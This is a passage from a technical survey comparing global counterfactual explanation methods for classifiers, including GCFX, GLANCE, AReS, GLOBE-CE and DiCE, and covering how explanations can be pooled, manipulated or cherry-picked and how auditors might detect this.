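If P also has the highest score, GCFX takes it first. Adding Q or R then brings coverage to eight molecules, but Q and R together would have covered all ten. Even so, choosing the largest gain at every step always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage. This guarantee doesn't carry over exactly to GCFX, because GCFX uses the combined score for its first choice.

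GCFX's coverage figures depend heavily on the distance threshold, since a looser threshold raises coverage without any change to the summary. The formula checks only whether a graph is close enough, so it relies on the candidates being valid. Exact edit distances take too long to compute, so Hu and Liu estimate them with a neural network.

A summary of this kind also leaves the reader to work out the edits for each molecule, because two molecules can be close to the same harmless molecule and need completely different edits to reach it. Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, return to shared changes by applying them to each graph's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the graph inside the model. A shared edit replaces a few of these numbers with learned values, and a decoder turns the edited list back into a graph.

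In one test, Zheng and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into graphs and learned edits that change a 0 into a 1. One edit adds a vertical stroke in the middle of wide zeros and fades the loop. Another fades more of the loop in zeros of medium width, and a third removes nearly all of it from narrow zeros, which already look somewhat like a 1.

Zheng and colleagues' method has to learn the edits while it trains the classifier, so it can't explain a model already in use. It also counts an input as covered if any of the edits leads to a graph with the wanted prediction, however far that graph is from the original, whereas GCFX sets a distance threshold. Coverage of 90 per cent would therefore be a weaker result for this method than for GCFX with a strict threshold.

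## Can good individual answers be pooled into a good group answer?

A bank might find, for each refused applicant, a change that would have led to approval. The easiest way to build a group summary is to pick the few changes that also work for the most other applicants. According to *A Two-Stage Algorithm for Cost-Efficient Multi-instance Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), much of the research on shared changes amounts to summarising or aggregating individual ones in this way.

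Ley and colleagues doubt that pooling would scale to many people, because each counterfactual takes time to compute. They also doubt that it would lead to reliable conclusions about the model. Chatzis and colleagues call pooling computationally demanding and often inconsistent. Kavouras and colleagues make the more basic objection that the best shared change may not be the best change for any individual. This objection would apply even if the individual answers were perfect and took no time to compute.

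### Two applicants and one change

Kavouras and colleagues make this point with a drawing of two people on the wrong side of a model's decision boundary, but it can also be shown with numbers. Suppose two refused applicants can each earn more (a) and pay off debt (b), both in thousands of pounds, at a cost of a + b. The model will approve person 1 if 2a + b is at least 4, and person 2 if a + 2b is at least 4.

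Extra income helps Person 1 more than paying off debt does, so the smallest change for Person 1 is (2, 0). Paying off debt helps Person 2 more, so the smallest change for Person 2 is (0, 2).

| Change (a, b) | Person 1: 2a + b | Person 2: a + 2b | Works for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | person 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | person 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1), their average | 3 | 3 | nobody | 2 |
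| (4/3, 4/3) | 4 | 4 | both | 8/3 |

The last row shows the cheapest change that works for both applicants. Adding the two conditions gives 3a + 3b ≥ 8, so no shared change can cost less than 8/3, or about £2,667. Picking one of the two individual answers never gives this change, and averaging them gives a change that works for neither applicant.

How much this matters depends on the length of the summary. If the bank can list two actions, the individual answers cover both people at an average cost of 2, which is better than the compromise.

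Whether pooling works also depends on the model. Logistic regression gives each feature the same weight for everyone, so if all the features are numbers that anyone can change freely, applicants differ only in how far they are from approval. The smallest change that gets the furthest applicant approved then works for everyone, and no smaller change could, because it would have to work for that applicant too. The example of the two applicants above is only possible with a model that weighs income and debt differently for different people.

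The result depends even on how cost is measured. If the cost were the larger of a and b instead of their sum, (4/3, 4/3) would be the best individual change for both applicants, and pooling would lose nothing.

The objection applies only to shared changes, not to feature counts. In the example, income changes in one of the two individual counterfactuals and debt in the other, so each feature has a change frequency of 50 per cent. These frequencies correctly describe what the two people need, whether or not a compromise exists.

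### A direct test on molecules

*Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a fair test. Its method, GCFExplainer, summarises a model with a few counterfactual graphs, as GCFX does. It moves through the space of possible graphs one edit at a time, favouring graphs that the model puts in the wanted class and that are close to many inputs. It then picks ten graphs greedily. For comparison, the researchers ran the same greedy step on pools of individual counterfactuals from two other methods, RCExplainer and CFF.

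The table gives the coverage of each ten-graph summary. The last column is for a version of GCFExplainer that doesn't favour any graphs as it moves.

| Dataset | Pooled from RCExplainer | Pooled from CFF | GCFExplainer | GCFExplainer, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (activity against cancer) | 15.2% | 17.6% | 27.9% | 13.3% |
| Mutagenicity | 32.0% | 30.4% | 37.1% | 29.2% |
| AIDS (activity against HIV) | 9.0% | 3.4% | 14.7% | 4.5% |
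| Proteins | 8.7% | 3.8% | 10.9% | 6.8% |

Searching for the group from the start gave the best results on all four datasets. Its coverage was on average 46.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of RCExplainer's pool, and its cost was 9.5 per cent lower.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the individual methods could only remove edges, while GCFExplainer could also add edges and add, remove or relabel nodes. But its unguided version could make all those edits and still did worse than RCExplainer's pool on every dataset. So the wider choice of edits can't fully explain GCFExplainer's advantage, although the guidance steers the search towards valid counterfactuals as well as widely shared ones.

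Huang and colleagues also found a real case like that of the two applicants. For four similar molecules in the AIDS data, each individual counterfactual was only two edits from its own molecule but more than five from the others. GCFExplainer found one graph within four edits of all four molecules, which a search for the closest counterfactual to any single molecule would have missed.

Pooling also wasn't reliably faster. Picking the ten graphs took less than a second with any method, so nearly all the time went on generating candidates. GCFExplainer generated them faster than both individual methods on three datasets, but took about three times as long as CFF on the protein dataset. Pooling saves time mainly when someone has already generated the individual counterfactuals.

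### Why group rules can beat individual answers

Rawal and Lakkaraju compared AReS with methods that find a change for each person separately, using three datasets and three kinds of model. In all nine comparisons, the changes AReS proposed had the lowest average measured difficulty. The share of people for whom its changes worked was the highest or within half a percentage point of the highest.

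This result should be impossible if the individual methods find the best change for each person, even though it looks like strong evidence for group summaries. Any shared change that works for a person is also available as their individual change, so their best individual change can't be harder to make.

This is because some of the individual answers were poor. One of the methods, AR, searches exhaustively but handles only linear models. For nonlinear models, Rawal and Lakkaraju ran it on linear approximations. On German Credit with a neural network, AR's changes, found using LIME's approximations, worked for only 10 per cent of people, compared with 78 per cent for AReS. With logistic regression, which needs no approximation, AR's changes worked for everyone and AReS's for at least 99.5 per cent.

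AReS still recommended easier changes there, but the experiment measured difficulty with the same feature scores that AReS is designed to minimise. These results show that a summary can give good individual advice. That part of the study didn't pool individual answers, so it doesn't show whether pooling good ones produces a good group answer.

The success rate of AReS stopped improving at about 10 to 15 rules, which suggests that summaries for these datasets don't need to be longer than that.

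### Joint searches can fail too

A compromise like (4/3, 4/3) is only useful if the search finds it, and there are far more possible shared changes than individual answers in a pool. AReS often runs out of time. Ley and colleagues compared it with GLOBE-CE and with Fast AReS, a quicker version of their own. These are the results for neural networks, with coverage first, then average cost and running time:

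| Dataset | AReS | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 51%, 2.31, 101 s | 64%, 1.45, 32 s | 66%, 1.53, 7 s |
| German Credit | 73%, 1.60, 2,712 s | 72%, 1.43, 13 s | 85%, 1.20, 2 s |
| Default Credit | 7%, 1.00, 7,984 s | 99.8%, 4.20, 37 s | 98.5%, 1.30, 4 s |
| HELOC | 5%, 1.00, 9,999 s | 52%, 5.50, 109 s | 93%, 4.30, 5 s |

On HELOC, a dataset on homeowners' credit lines, AReS covered only one person in twenty after almost three hours, while GLOBE-CE covered most people in five seconds. With logistic regression on German Credit, AReS covered slightly more people than GLOBE-CE, 85 per cent compared with 82 per cent, but took about an hour.

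AReS's problem is mostly its search, not its if-then rules. In *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) generated 119,708 candidate rules for German Credit in 40 seconds. Testing them all took another 300 seconds, but the rules tested in the first five seconds together covered 84 per cent of people. A shorter list, made by keeping only the most common combinations of feature values, covered 27 per cent. By generating many candidates and testing only some, Fast AReS reached success rates in five minutes that took AReS 45 minutes on German Credit and more than 18 hours on HELOC.

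HELOC is especially hard for AReS because all its features are numeric, and AReS has to divide them into bins. The changes AReS proposes are unrealistic with few bins, and the search takes too long with many.

### Four actions or hundreds of distances

GLOBE-CE does much worse in Kavouras and colleagues' experiments, which allowed each method at most four actions. They compared GLANCE (the clustering version) with five competitors on five datasets and three kinds of model. This made 72 comparisons, excluding three cases in which counterfactual explanation trees didn't finish. GLANCE won 39 and lost one, where winning meant being at least as good on both coverage and cost and better on one of them.

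GLANCE's one loss was narrow. It had 99.94 per cent coverage at a cost of 11.24, against 99.96 per cent and 11.07 for a version of GLOBE-CE with several directions. In the other 32 comparisons, neither method was better on both measures. Fourteen of these were against Fast AReS, whose costs were low because it covered few people. When Kavouras and colleagues dropped every result with coverage under 80 per cent, GLANCE won 32 of the remaining 45 comparisons.

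Because Kavouras and colleagues count each of GLOBE-CE's distances as an action, they let it use only four. They also ran it without the limit:

| Dataset and model | GLOBE-CE, no limit | GLOBE-CE, four distances | GLANCE, four actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 100%, cost 1.20 (545 actions) | 99.9%, cost 2.68 | 100%, cost 1.04 |
| HELOC, neural network | 84.3%, cost 2.63 (225 actions) | 42.7%, cost 11.77 | 99.9%, cost 11.24 |
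| Default Credit, XGBoost | 94.6%, cost 1.05 (41 actions) | 82.7%, cost 20.82 | 98.1%, cost 3.68 |
| Default Credit, logistic regression | 99.9%, cost 1.08 (5 actions) | 99.9%, cost 3.42 | 100%, cost 1.05 |

With only four distances to choose from, many people have to go further than necessary, and for some none of the four works. On Default Credit with XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, the average change required rose about twentyfold. Ley and colleagues' good results therefore depend on the freedom to choose distances, which Kavouras and colleagues take away, so the two papers measure different things.

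The last row suggests that the limit on actions doesn't fully explain the higher cost. GLOBE-CE needed an average of only 4.6 actions there without a limit, yet its cost more than tripled when it was restricted to four. Losing less than one action shouldn't raise the cost that much if the other four are well chosen. GLOBE-CE normally spaces its distances evenly, which is fine with a thousand of them but could easily be wasteful with four. Choosing the four distances to suit the applicants might have given a better result.

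GLANCE was successful but slower than GLOBE-CE. It usually finished within 300 seconds, compared with 20 for GLOBE-CE, while the counterfactual explanation trees took up to 17,000 seconds.

### What goes into the pool

GLANCE is partly a pooling method, since its candidate actions are ordinary counterfactuals for the average members of clusters. It can avoid the problem in the two-applicant example because its candidates include actions that aren't the lowest-cost option for anyone. If either applicant's list had included (1.5, 1.5), a pool would have covered both people at a cost of 3, only slightly above the minimum.

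GroupCF, from *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023), is also close to pooling, since it looks for a common feature value among the changes that flip the predictions for several similar cases. GLANCE beat it outright in 9 of 15 comparisons and never lost. However, the comparisons used a version of GroupCF that Kavouras and colleagues wrote themselves because they found the original code hard to follow.

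The quality of the candidates can matter more than the method of combining them. Kavouras and colleagues ran GLANCE on HELOC with logistic regression and varied the candidate generator. Four actions covered 99.9 per cent of people at a cost of 21.52 when the candidates came from the nearest approved applicants in the data, and everyone at a cost of 1.40 when they came from random changes to the three most important features.

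In CEL, the July 2026 benchmark, Furman and colleagues found that no method was best on every measure. GLANCE's group changes were valid about as often as the counterfactuals of individual methods, but the individual counterfactuals looked more like real records, because a shared change tends to give people at the edge of a group unusual combinations of values. T-CREx, which assigns changes through a tree, stayed closer to the original records but seldom flipped the prediction. Among the methods for whole populations, GLOBE-CE and a one-group version of GLANCE were nearly always valid, while AReS was valid only 17 per cent of the time on the Adult census data.

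CEL doesn't settle the dispute about pooling, because Furman and colleagues didn't pool the individual methods' answers. They also describe GLANCE as letting the size of a change vary from person to person, whereas Kavouras and colleagues define GLANCE's actions as fixed. If the benchmark's version does vary the size, its one-group result is weak evidence about whether one fixed action can work for a whole population.

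SOGAR, a method by Chatzis and colleagues, avoids the risk of a poor pool by considering every action on a long list for every group that a small decision tree can define. Each action makes up to three changes. SOGAR is guaranteed to find the best trees of that size for the actions on the list. On German Credit with LightGBM, another tree-based model, SOGAR's actions failed for 3 per cent of people at a cost of 0.11, while GLANCE's failed for under 1 per cent at a cost of 0.52. SOGAR took 42 seconds and GLANCE took nine.

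SOGAR had the lowest total of cost and failure rate on all four datasets and all three models, but the cost measure favours it. Chatzis and colleagues define cost as the furthest that any one feature moves through the population's ranking, so moving from the 20th to the 60th percentile of income costs 0.4, and smaller changes to other features add nothing. SOGAR minimises exactly this quantity, whereas GLANCE was designed for costs that add up across features. The choice between them is also less clear on the Adult data with LightGBM, where GLANCE's actions worked for more than 99 per cent of people at a cost of 0.93, while SOGAR's cost 0.35 but failed for 17 per cent.

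## Do the counts describe the model or the search method?

Under most models, each person has many more valid counterfactuals than any generator returns, so a change frequency depends partly on which ones the generator finds. A bank might conclude that its model relies heavily on income when its generator merely tries changes to income first.

The two mountain cases in Amgoud and Cooper's outing classifier, the climber on a mild day and the skier on a freezing day, show the problem. Suppose the friend would accept any other outing. Each case then has four one-feature counterfactuals, two with a new temperature and two with a new activity. The change frequencies depend on which of them the generator returns:

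| Generator | Counterfactuals per case | Temperature | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns every one-feature change | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tries temperature first | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tries activity first | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Tries temperature first | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Returns every valid record | 7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The model is the same in every row. All the one-feature changes are equally far from the original record, so the generator can't use distance to choose between them and might use the order of the columns in the data file instead. The second and fourth rows use the same generator, which moves on to activities in the fourth row only because it has no new temperatures left.

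### How the distance measure picks the feature

The distance measure can change the answer even when there is no tie. In Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues' two-feature model, which approves when 0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.5, a case with both features at 1 loses its approval if x₁ falls by about 0.11 or x₂ by about 0.5. These are the best counterfactuals under four reasonable rules:

| Rule | Reduction in x₁ | Reduction in x₂ | Features counted |
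|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total change | 0.111 | 0 | x₁ |
| Smallest sum of squared changes | 0.106 | 0.024 | both |
| Fewest features changed | 0.111 or 0 | 0 or 0.5 | either one |
| Smallest total change, if x₂ varies five times as much as x₁ in the data | 0 | 0.5 | x₂ |

The last rule uses the distance in Wachter's method and picks x₂ whenever x₂ varies more than 4.5 times as much as x₁. A change in the population can therefore switch the count from one feature to the other, even if the model stays the same.

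Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues ran real counterfactual generators on this case, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. DiCE changed x₁ in 97.5 per cent of its counterfactuals and x₂ in 96.7 per cent. For Wachter's method the figures were 100 and 97.5 per cent. The smallest total change would have left x₂ unchanged. The search probably changed it anyway because it starts from random values and seldom returns a continuous feature to exactly its original value. A threshold like FLEX's would remove the smallest of these changes.

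SHAP also depends on the analyst's choice of comparison data. It gave x₁ all the credit when the comparison was the median of the data, but split the credit 0.69 to 0.28 when the comparison was the whole training set.

### The 2021 comparison

The same paper compared feature rankings on the three lending and income datasets used in its necessity tests. It ranked features by how often DiCE and Wachter's method changed them, and by their average LIME and SHAP scores.

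All four methods broadly agreed on LendingClub, where the loan grade dominates. On Adult-Income, the two counts agreed less with LIME and SHAP as the researchers requested more counterfactuals. The first counterfactual can change the most influential feature, but a varied set also has to change others. When the researchers requested four, DiCE changed weekly working hours almost twice as often as it changed sex, although LIME ranked sex fourth and hours sixth.

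The differences were largest on German-Credit, which has 20 features. DiCE most often changed the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of people the applicant has to support, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th. Wachter's method most often changed the credit amount, which LIME ranked 16th. The correlation between DiCE's frequencies and the LIME or SHAP scores stayed below 0.25 however many counterfactuals the researchers requested, and was sometimes negative. Wachter's counts were closer to the LIME and SHAP scores than to DiCE's counts.

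DiCE's top two features were the same for 98 per cent of the test cases. This seems more likely to come from a preference built into DiCE's search than from the model. If the model relied on those two features for almost everybody, Wachter's method should have changed them often too. The researchers suggest that when there are more features, DiCE has more ways to flip a prediction using ones that LIME and SHAP rate as unimportant.

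The settings within DiCE mattered much less. Reducing the weight on diversity from 1 to 0.5 or 0.25 gave nearly the same frequencies, with correlations above 0.96 on every dataset. An analyst who checks a ranking only by adjusting this weight could therefore think the ranking is far more stable than it is.

Whether the hospital admissions model looks fair can depend on how its features are ranked. LIME ranked complaints such as chest pain above demographic features on average, which would make the model look fair. DiCE's counts put demographic and triage features above complaints, and SHAP also ranked demographic features highly. This compares a count with two attribution methods, so it doesn't show that two counterfactual generators would disagree about fairness.

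The researchers who built the original hospital models had found that five of the nine demographic features, including race and gender, were important in a smaller model. This casts doubt on LIME's reassuring result, although such features can be legitimate medical signals. DiCE's ranking also has a weakness, because DiCE was set to find eight counterfactuals per patient but found eight distinct, valid ones for only 53 of the 200.

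### Ten generators on 40 datasets

The 2021 study had only two generators. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, tested ten, four of which were versions of NICE. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets and explained 200 cases per model. One of their measures is the average share of features that a generator changes, which equals the average change frequency across all features. These are the results for six of the generators:

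| Generator | Neural networks | Random forests |
|---|---|---|
| NICE, fewest changes | 13.9% | 15.7% |
| NICE, shortest distance | 14.9% | 18.7% |
| DiCE, random search | 32.4% | 40.4% |
| WIT, nearest real record | 45.4% | 44.8% |
| CFproto | 50.2% | 57.9% |
| GeCo | 73.6% | 74.0% |

With these averages, the change frequencies on a 20-feature dataset would add up to about 3 for the first generator and 15 for the last. Switching from a neural network to a random forest made far less difference than switching generators. A frequency of 0.4 would be high for the first version of NICE and low for GeCo, so frequencies from different generators aren't comparable.

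These averages don't show whether the rankings differ, since one generator might change every feature more often. The overlap between explanations is better evidence. For random forests, DiCE left unchanged 54 per cent of the features that the fewest-changes version of NICE had changed. Picking 40 per cent of the features at random would miss about 60 per cent, so DiCE matched NICE's choices only slightly better than chance. The comparison is rough because both figures are averages over very different datasets. The two versions of NICE in the table agreed much more closely, as expected, because they use the same search with similar goals.

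In one census example, the model predicted a low income for a 26-year-old widow working in craft and repair. To reverse that prediction, two versions of NICE changed only her capital gains. DiCE changed her capital gains and age, while another generator, SEDC, changed her sex, marital status, relationship, age and education. One generator found no counterfactual, and the rest together changed every recorded feature except capital losses.

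Brughmans and colleagues conclude that the disagreement depends on the dataset and the generator, and hardly at all on the classifier. Counts may still contain information about the model, because two accurate models trained on the same data may well rely on the same features, in which case their counterfactuals should look alike. Counts also passed the tests described earlier in which some features were irrelevant by design. If a generator undoes every unnecessary change, a feature that the model doesn't use will have a frequency of zero.

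Even naming the generator may not identify the search method, because DiCE offers several. One minimises a loss that includes a reward for diversity, but Brughmans and colleagues used DiCE's random search. Keshtmand and colleagues must also have used a method other than the loss-based one, which can't handle their random forests. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, found larger differences between DiCE's search methods than between repeated runs of its random search.

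### When the search misses the nearest counterfactual

Generators disagree partly because they have different objectives, but a generator can also fail to meet its own objective. Wachter's method and the original DiCE improve a candidate in small steps, so they can get stuck at a counterfactual that is far from the nearest one.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest model owner could exploit this. They trained neural networks on which the search stopped too early for ordinary records but not for slightly altered ones. One network predicted whether US communities had violent crime. With Wachter's method, the average distance to a counterfactual was 35.7 for majority-Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would have found almost no difference. But after a slight change to the other communities' records,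 the search found counterfactuals that were on average only 1.8 away from the original records.

The standard search had therefore missed counterfactuals 20 times closer than the ones it found. This factor was between 1.8 and 4.5 in the seven other tests, which covered three more generators and a credit dataset. The network in the 20-fold case was about as accurate as an ordinary one, so its accuracy would not have shown that it was different.

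Slack and colleagues measured distances, not how often each feature changed. Still, if a search misses the nearest counterfactual by so much, there is little reason to expect it to change the same features as that counterfactual. The researchers built these networks to mislead, so the results don't show how often ordinary training produces the same problem.

They also tested defences. Starting the search from a randomly altered record cut the factor from about 20 to 1.2, but the manipulated network's accuracy was then 75 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for an ordinary network. Searching over fewer features and using a smaller network also helped, although the smaller network was less accurate.

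### Choosing a convenient answer

A bank can keep a feature out of an explanation without manipulating its model if it can choose among genuine counterfactuals. In Brughmans and colleagues' tests, at least one of the ten generators left a given feature unchanged 99.6 per cent of the time. This is partly expected, because the version of NICE that makes the fewest changes leaves about 85 per cent of features unchanged on its own. But when it did change a feature, at least one other generator almost always left that feature unchanged. Including a particular feature was harder, since only 62 to 63 per cent of features appeared in at least one explanation.

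*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) gives the example of an applicant refused credit, where the provider of the explanation could make it include any feature by switching generators. A provider can also change a generator's settings or rerun a random search until it gets an explanation it likes.

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as reporting a counterfactual that isn't the best one under the provider's own procedure and ranking rule. In one example, the model refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender. Another raises her income to €26,000 and her age to 31, and gives her a permanent job.

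The first counterfactual is better if the rule is to change as few features as possible. The second is slightly better under an ordinary distance on rescaled features, 1.025 compared with 1.044. A bank that wanted to hide the role of gender could look at both counterfactuals and then claim that it had always preferred the second rule.

The researchers also tested whether an auditor could detect such a choice. They ran DiCE's random search ten times for each person in a census dataset and favoured counterfactuals that left sex, relationship and marital status unchanged, while claiming to favour those with the fewest changes. The first ten cases showed no sign of this, but eight of the first 100 had a counterfactual that was clearly worse than another under the stated rule.

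The usual quality measures were no better as a warning. In a larger experiment, the researchers compared unrestricted searches with searches that could not change sensitive features. The restricted search changed fewer features on average in 25 of 100 comparisons. Changing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, often affected the quality measures more than the restriction did. The generator's seed had a larger effect than the model's training seed.

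A population summary should make this kind of omission easier to catch, though Hinns and colleagues didn't test that. An auditor who can rerun the generator could count how often its counterfactuals change a person's recorded sex across 500 people, then compare that with the frequency in the bank's report. A persistent gap would be hard to explain as chance. But an auditor who sees only the published explanations has nothing to compare them with, and even one who reruns the generator successfully can't tell from the results which other generators the bank tried first.

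### Equally accurate models

A count can also change when the model does, even if the new model is just as accurate. Slack and colleagues cite work by Pawelczyk and colleagues, who found that a counterfactual for one model may not work for another equally good model.

Suppose that the data contain no skiers on mild days, and that a second outing classifier differs from the first only by sending them to the mountain. The data can't show which classifier is better. Both send the same three recorded cases to the cinema, and the change frequencies, averaged over all the one-feature changes that avoid it, are:

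| Classifier | Temperature | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Alternative | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The search is complete for both classifiers, so the difference comes from the models. It matters to anyone who treats a count as evidence about lending or accidents in general. An auditor of one model can accept it, as long as the bank doesn't retrain that model.

*Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* addresses this problem by defining counterfactual explanations over groups of models instead of a single model. For a loan application, one could check whether a change would lead to approval under all the equally accurate models or only some. A change that works for all of them is safer advice, but it may be larger than the model in use requires.

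### Choosing a generator for its purpose

Keshtmand and colleagues treat the dependence on the generator as an advantage. FLEX works with any generator, so the analyst can choose one that favours few changes or changes that people can make. The frequencies then show what matters for that purpose. Wachter and colleagues likewise thought the right distance measure depends on the case.

This is a good answer for recourse. An applicant can reduce a debt but can't become younger, so a count that excludes changes of age is more useful to them. It works less well for an audit, because a feature the generator may not change has a frequency of zero however heavily the model relies on it. FLEX's accident ranking, for example, can't show whether the model used the driver's sex.

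The reply also depends on somebody having chosen the generator for a reason. Laugel and colleagues found that researchers usually explain why they want properties such as closeness and few changes, but rarely why they combine them as they do. These goals often conflict. Some generators find a close counterfactual and then reduce the number of changes, while others exclude unrealistic records and then look for the closest one left. Many minimise an overall objective that is never stated.

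FLEX's tests used only DiCE, so they don't show how much the ranking would change with another generator. The credit score's lead in the loan data looks large enough to hold under some changes of method, but the order of the accident features looks much more likely to change.

### Running several generators

If no single generator is clearly right, an analyst can run several. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) pools the counterfactuals from several generators and selects one. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) also recommends such ensembles, because even very similar methods can produce significantly different counterfactuals. It reports that the selected counterfactuals were competitive with those of the best single methods.

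Selecting one answer helps an applicant, but it hides the disagreement between generators that an auditor needs to see. Brughmans and colleagues also warn that different ways of combining counterfactuals might disagree with each other. For a summary, it would be better to keep each generator's frequencies separate and report the range.

In the mountain cases, the range for both features is 0 to 1. That is too wide to rank them, but it correctly shows that neither feature has to change. A narrow range would be more informative. If every generator changed the credit score in at least 70 per cent of its counterfactuals, the claim that the model relies on that score would be much stronger. Even then, a search that could not change the credit score might succeed, as happened in the sufficiency tests for the top features on other datasets.

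The range depends on which generators are included. A list of four versions of NICE would make it look too narrow, and including GeCo would raise the upper end for almost every feature. Undoing unneeded changes before counting would make the comparison fairer. Repeated runs of one generator are also useful, but they measure only the randomness of its search, not a preference that every run shares. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers announce their seeds in advance, and that regulators agree on standard methods for each field.

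Reporting more counterfactuals per person can also help. Leofante and Potyka (2024), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, show that reporting several can guarantee some robustness, but that the number needed can be prohibitively large, so their practical method reports a smaller, varied selection.

### Counting every counterfactual

For a small model, an analyst can avoid the search by listing every counterfactual. With nine possible outings, this takes a few minutes by hand. The list is the same whoever makes it, so search order and random seed can't affect the count.

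The analyst still has to decide which counterfactuals belong on the list. Even the mountain frequencies depend on whether both features may change at once. With continuous features, a complete list is useless for counting. Almost every record on the other side of the two-feature model's boundary differs from the original in both x₁ and x₂, so both frequencies would be 1. The same would be true of any model whose features are all continuous, even if most of them had no effect on its output.

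Complete lists also become impossible for larger models. Hinns and colleagues point out that the set of possible counterfactuals is finite in practice, because computers store numbers with limited precision, but it is usually enormous. Proving that a reported counterfactual is the best one may require checking them all, though finding a single better one would disprove it. Repeated runs of a random generator can't show that a list is complete, because the next run might always find something new.

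The analyst doesn't need a complete list, however, if they specify which changes to consider and sample from them. In the two-feature model, lowering x₁ alone flips the decision for any new value below about 0.89, and lowering x₂ alone flips it for any value below 0.5. If new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 89 per cent of changes to x₁ and 50 per cent of changes to x₂ flip the decision. Among the changes that flip it, 64 per cent are to x₁ and 36 per cent to x₂. These figures don't depend on a distance measure, and they still show that x₁ has more influence.

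The same calculation works for a large model. An auditor can repeatedly pick a person at random, give one feature a new value from someone else's record, and run the model. With 2,000 trials per feature, the estimated share of changes that flip the prediction would usually be within about two percentage points of the true share. DiCE's random search similarly starts by changing one feature to values from other records, so its counts may be easier to interpret than those of a more elaborate search, at least when single changes often work.

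This estimate is narrower than a generator's output because it misses features that matter only in combination. Sampling changes to two or three features at a time would find some of these combinations, but 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Sampling also treats a large change the same as a small one, so an applicant who wants the easiest way to get a loan still needs a search and a measure of how difficult each change is.

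## What an average over a population hides

A bank can choose a suitable generator, check that every counterfactual is valid, and still draw the wrong conclusion from the average, because very different populations can have the same change frequencies. Those differences can matter a great deal to the people in them.

### A choice for everyone or for nobody

Suppose a model rejects two populations of loan applicants. In population 1, half the applicants could get the loan only by earning more, and the other half only by paying off debt. In population 2, either change alone would be enough for every applicant. If the generator returns every single-feature change that works, income and debt both have a change frequency of 0.5 in both populations.

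| | Only income works | Only debt works | Either works | Change frequency of each | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Population 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

The difference matters when one option becomes unavailable. If nobody can get a pay rise during a recession, half of population 1 has no way to get a loan, while everyone in population 2 can still get one by paying off debt.

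The standard deviation across people, which FLEX reports with each frequency, separates the two populations here, but only if the generator returns several counterfactuals per person. If it returned one and picked the route at random, each applicant in population 2 would have an income frequency of 0 or 1, and the standard deviation would be about 0.5, as in population 1. The first three columns of the table are more reliable. An analyst can fill them in by searching twice for each person, once with only income allowed to change and once with only debt.

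In FLEX's loan data, the credit score had a frequency of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.24. If each applicant's counterfactuals had either always changed the score or never changed it, the standard deviation would have been 0.43. So at least some applicants had some counterfactuals that changed the score and others that didn't.

### Changes that work only together

Frequencies for single features also lose track of which changes go together. In the next two populations, every applicant has to make two changes at once:

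| | Half the applicants need | The other half need |
|---|---|---|
| Population 3 | higher income and a longer loan | less debt and a guarantor |
| Population 4 | higher income and less debt | a longer loan and a guarantor |

In populations 3 and 4, all four features have a frequency of 0.5, and every counterfactual changes two features. An adviser who saw only the frequencies might tell applicants to earn more and pay off debt. This advice would work for half of the applicants in population 4 and none in population 3.

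A table of joint changes restores the missing information. For each pair of features j and l, it gives the share of counterfactuals that change both:

Fⱼₗ = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σₖ 1[features j and l both change]

In population 3, the entry for income and loan length is 0.5 and the entry for income and debt is 0. In population 4, the two values are swapped. If the changes were independent, both entries would be 0.25.

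The table is short enough to publish, since FLEX's 11 loan features make only 55 pairs. Keshtmand and colleagues report that 1,460 of their 2,000 accident counterfactuals changed at most two features, but they don't report which features changed together. Pairs would describe most of the 2,000 well. The other 540 changed three or more, so some may depend on larger combinations.

A high entry doesn't prove that both changes were needed, so the analyst should undo any unnecessary ones before counting.

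### Up or down

A change frequency counts increases and decreases alike. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a model that favours applicants who have spent two to four years in their current job over those who have spent five or more. To reach the favoured range, an applicant with one year in the job needs more time there, while one with five years needs less. If every counterfactual changes length of employment, that feature's change frequency is 1, whether all the applicants need more time or half of them need less.

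Averaging the changes can make a feature that matters look irrelevant. If half the applicants need one more year and half need one less, the average change is zero. FLEX avoids this cancellation by averaging the sizes of the changes, but that doesn't show their direction. The simplest remedy is to report separately the shares of counterfactuals that raise and lower the feature. For a categorical feature, a table of old and new values serves the same purpose.

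Explanations for individuals can also leave out the direction. US credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, usually no more than four. Barocas and colleagues point out that the official interpretation of the rules allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

### People with no counterfactual

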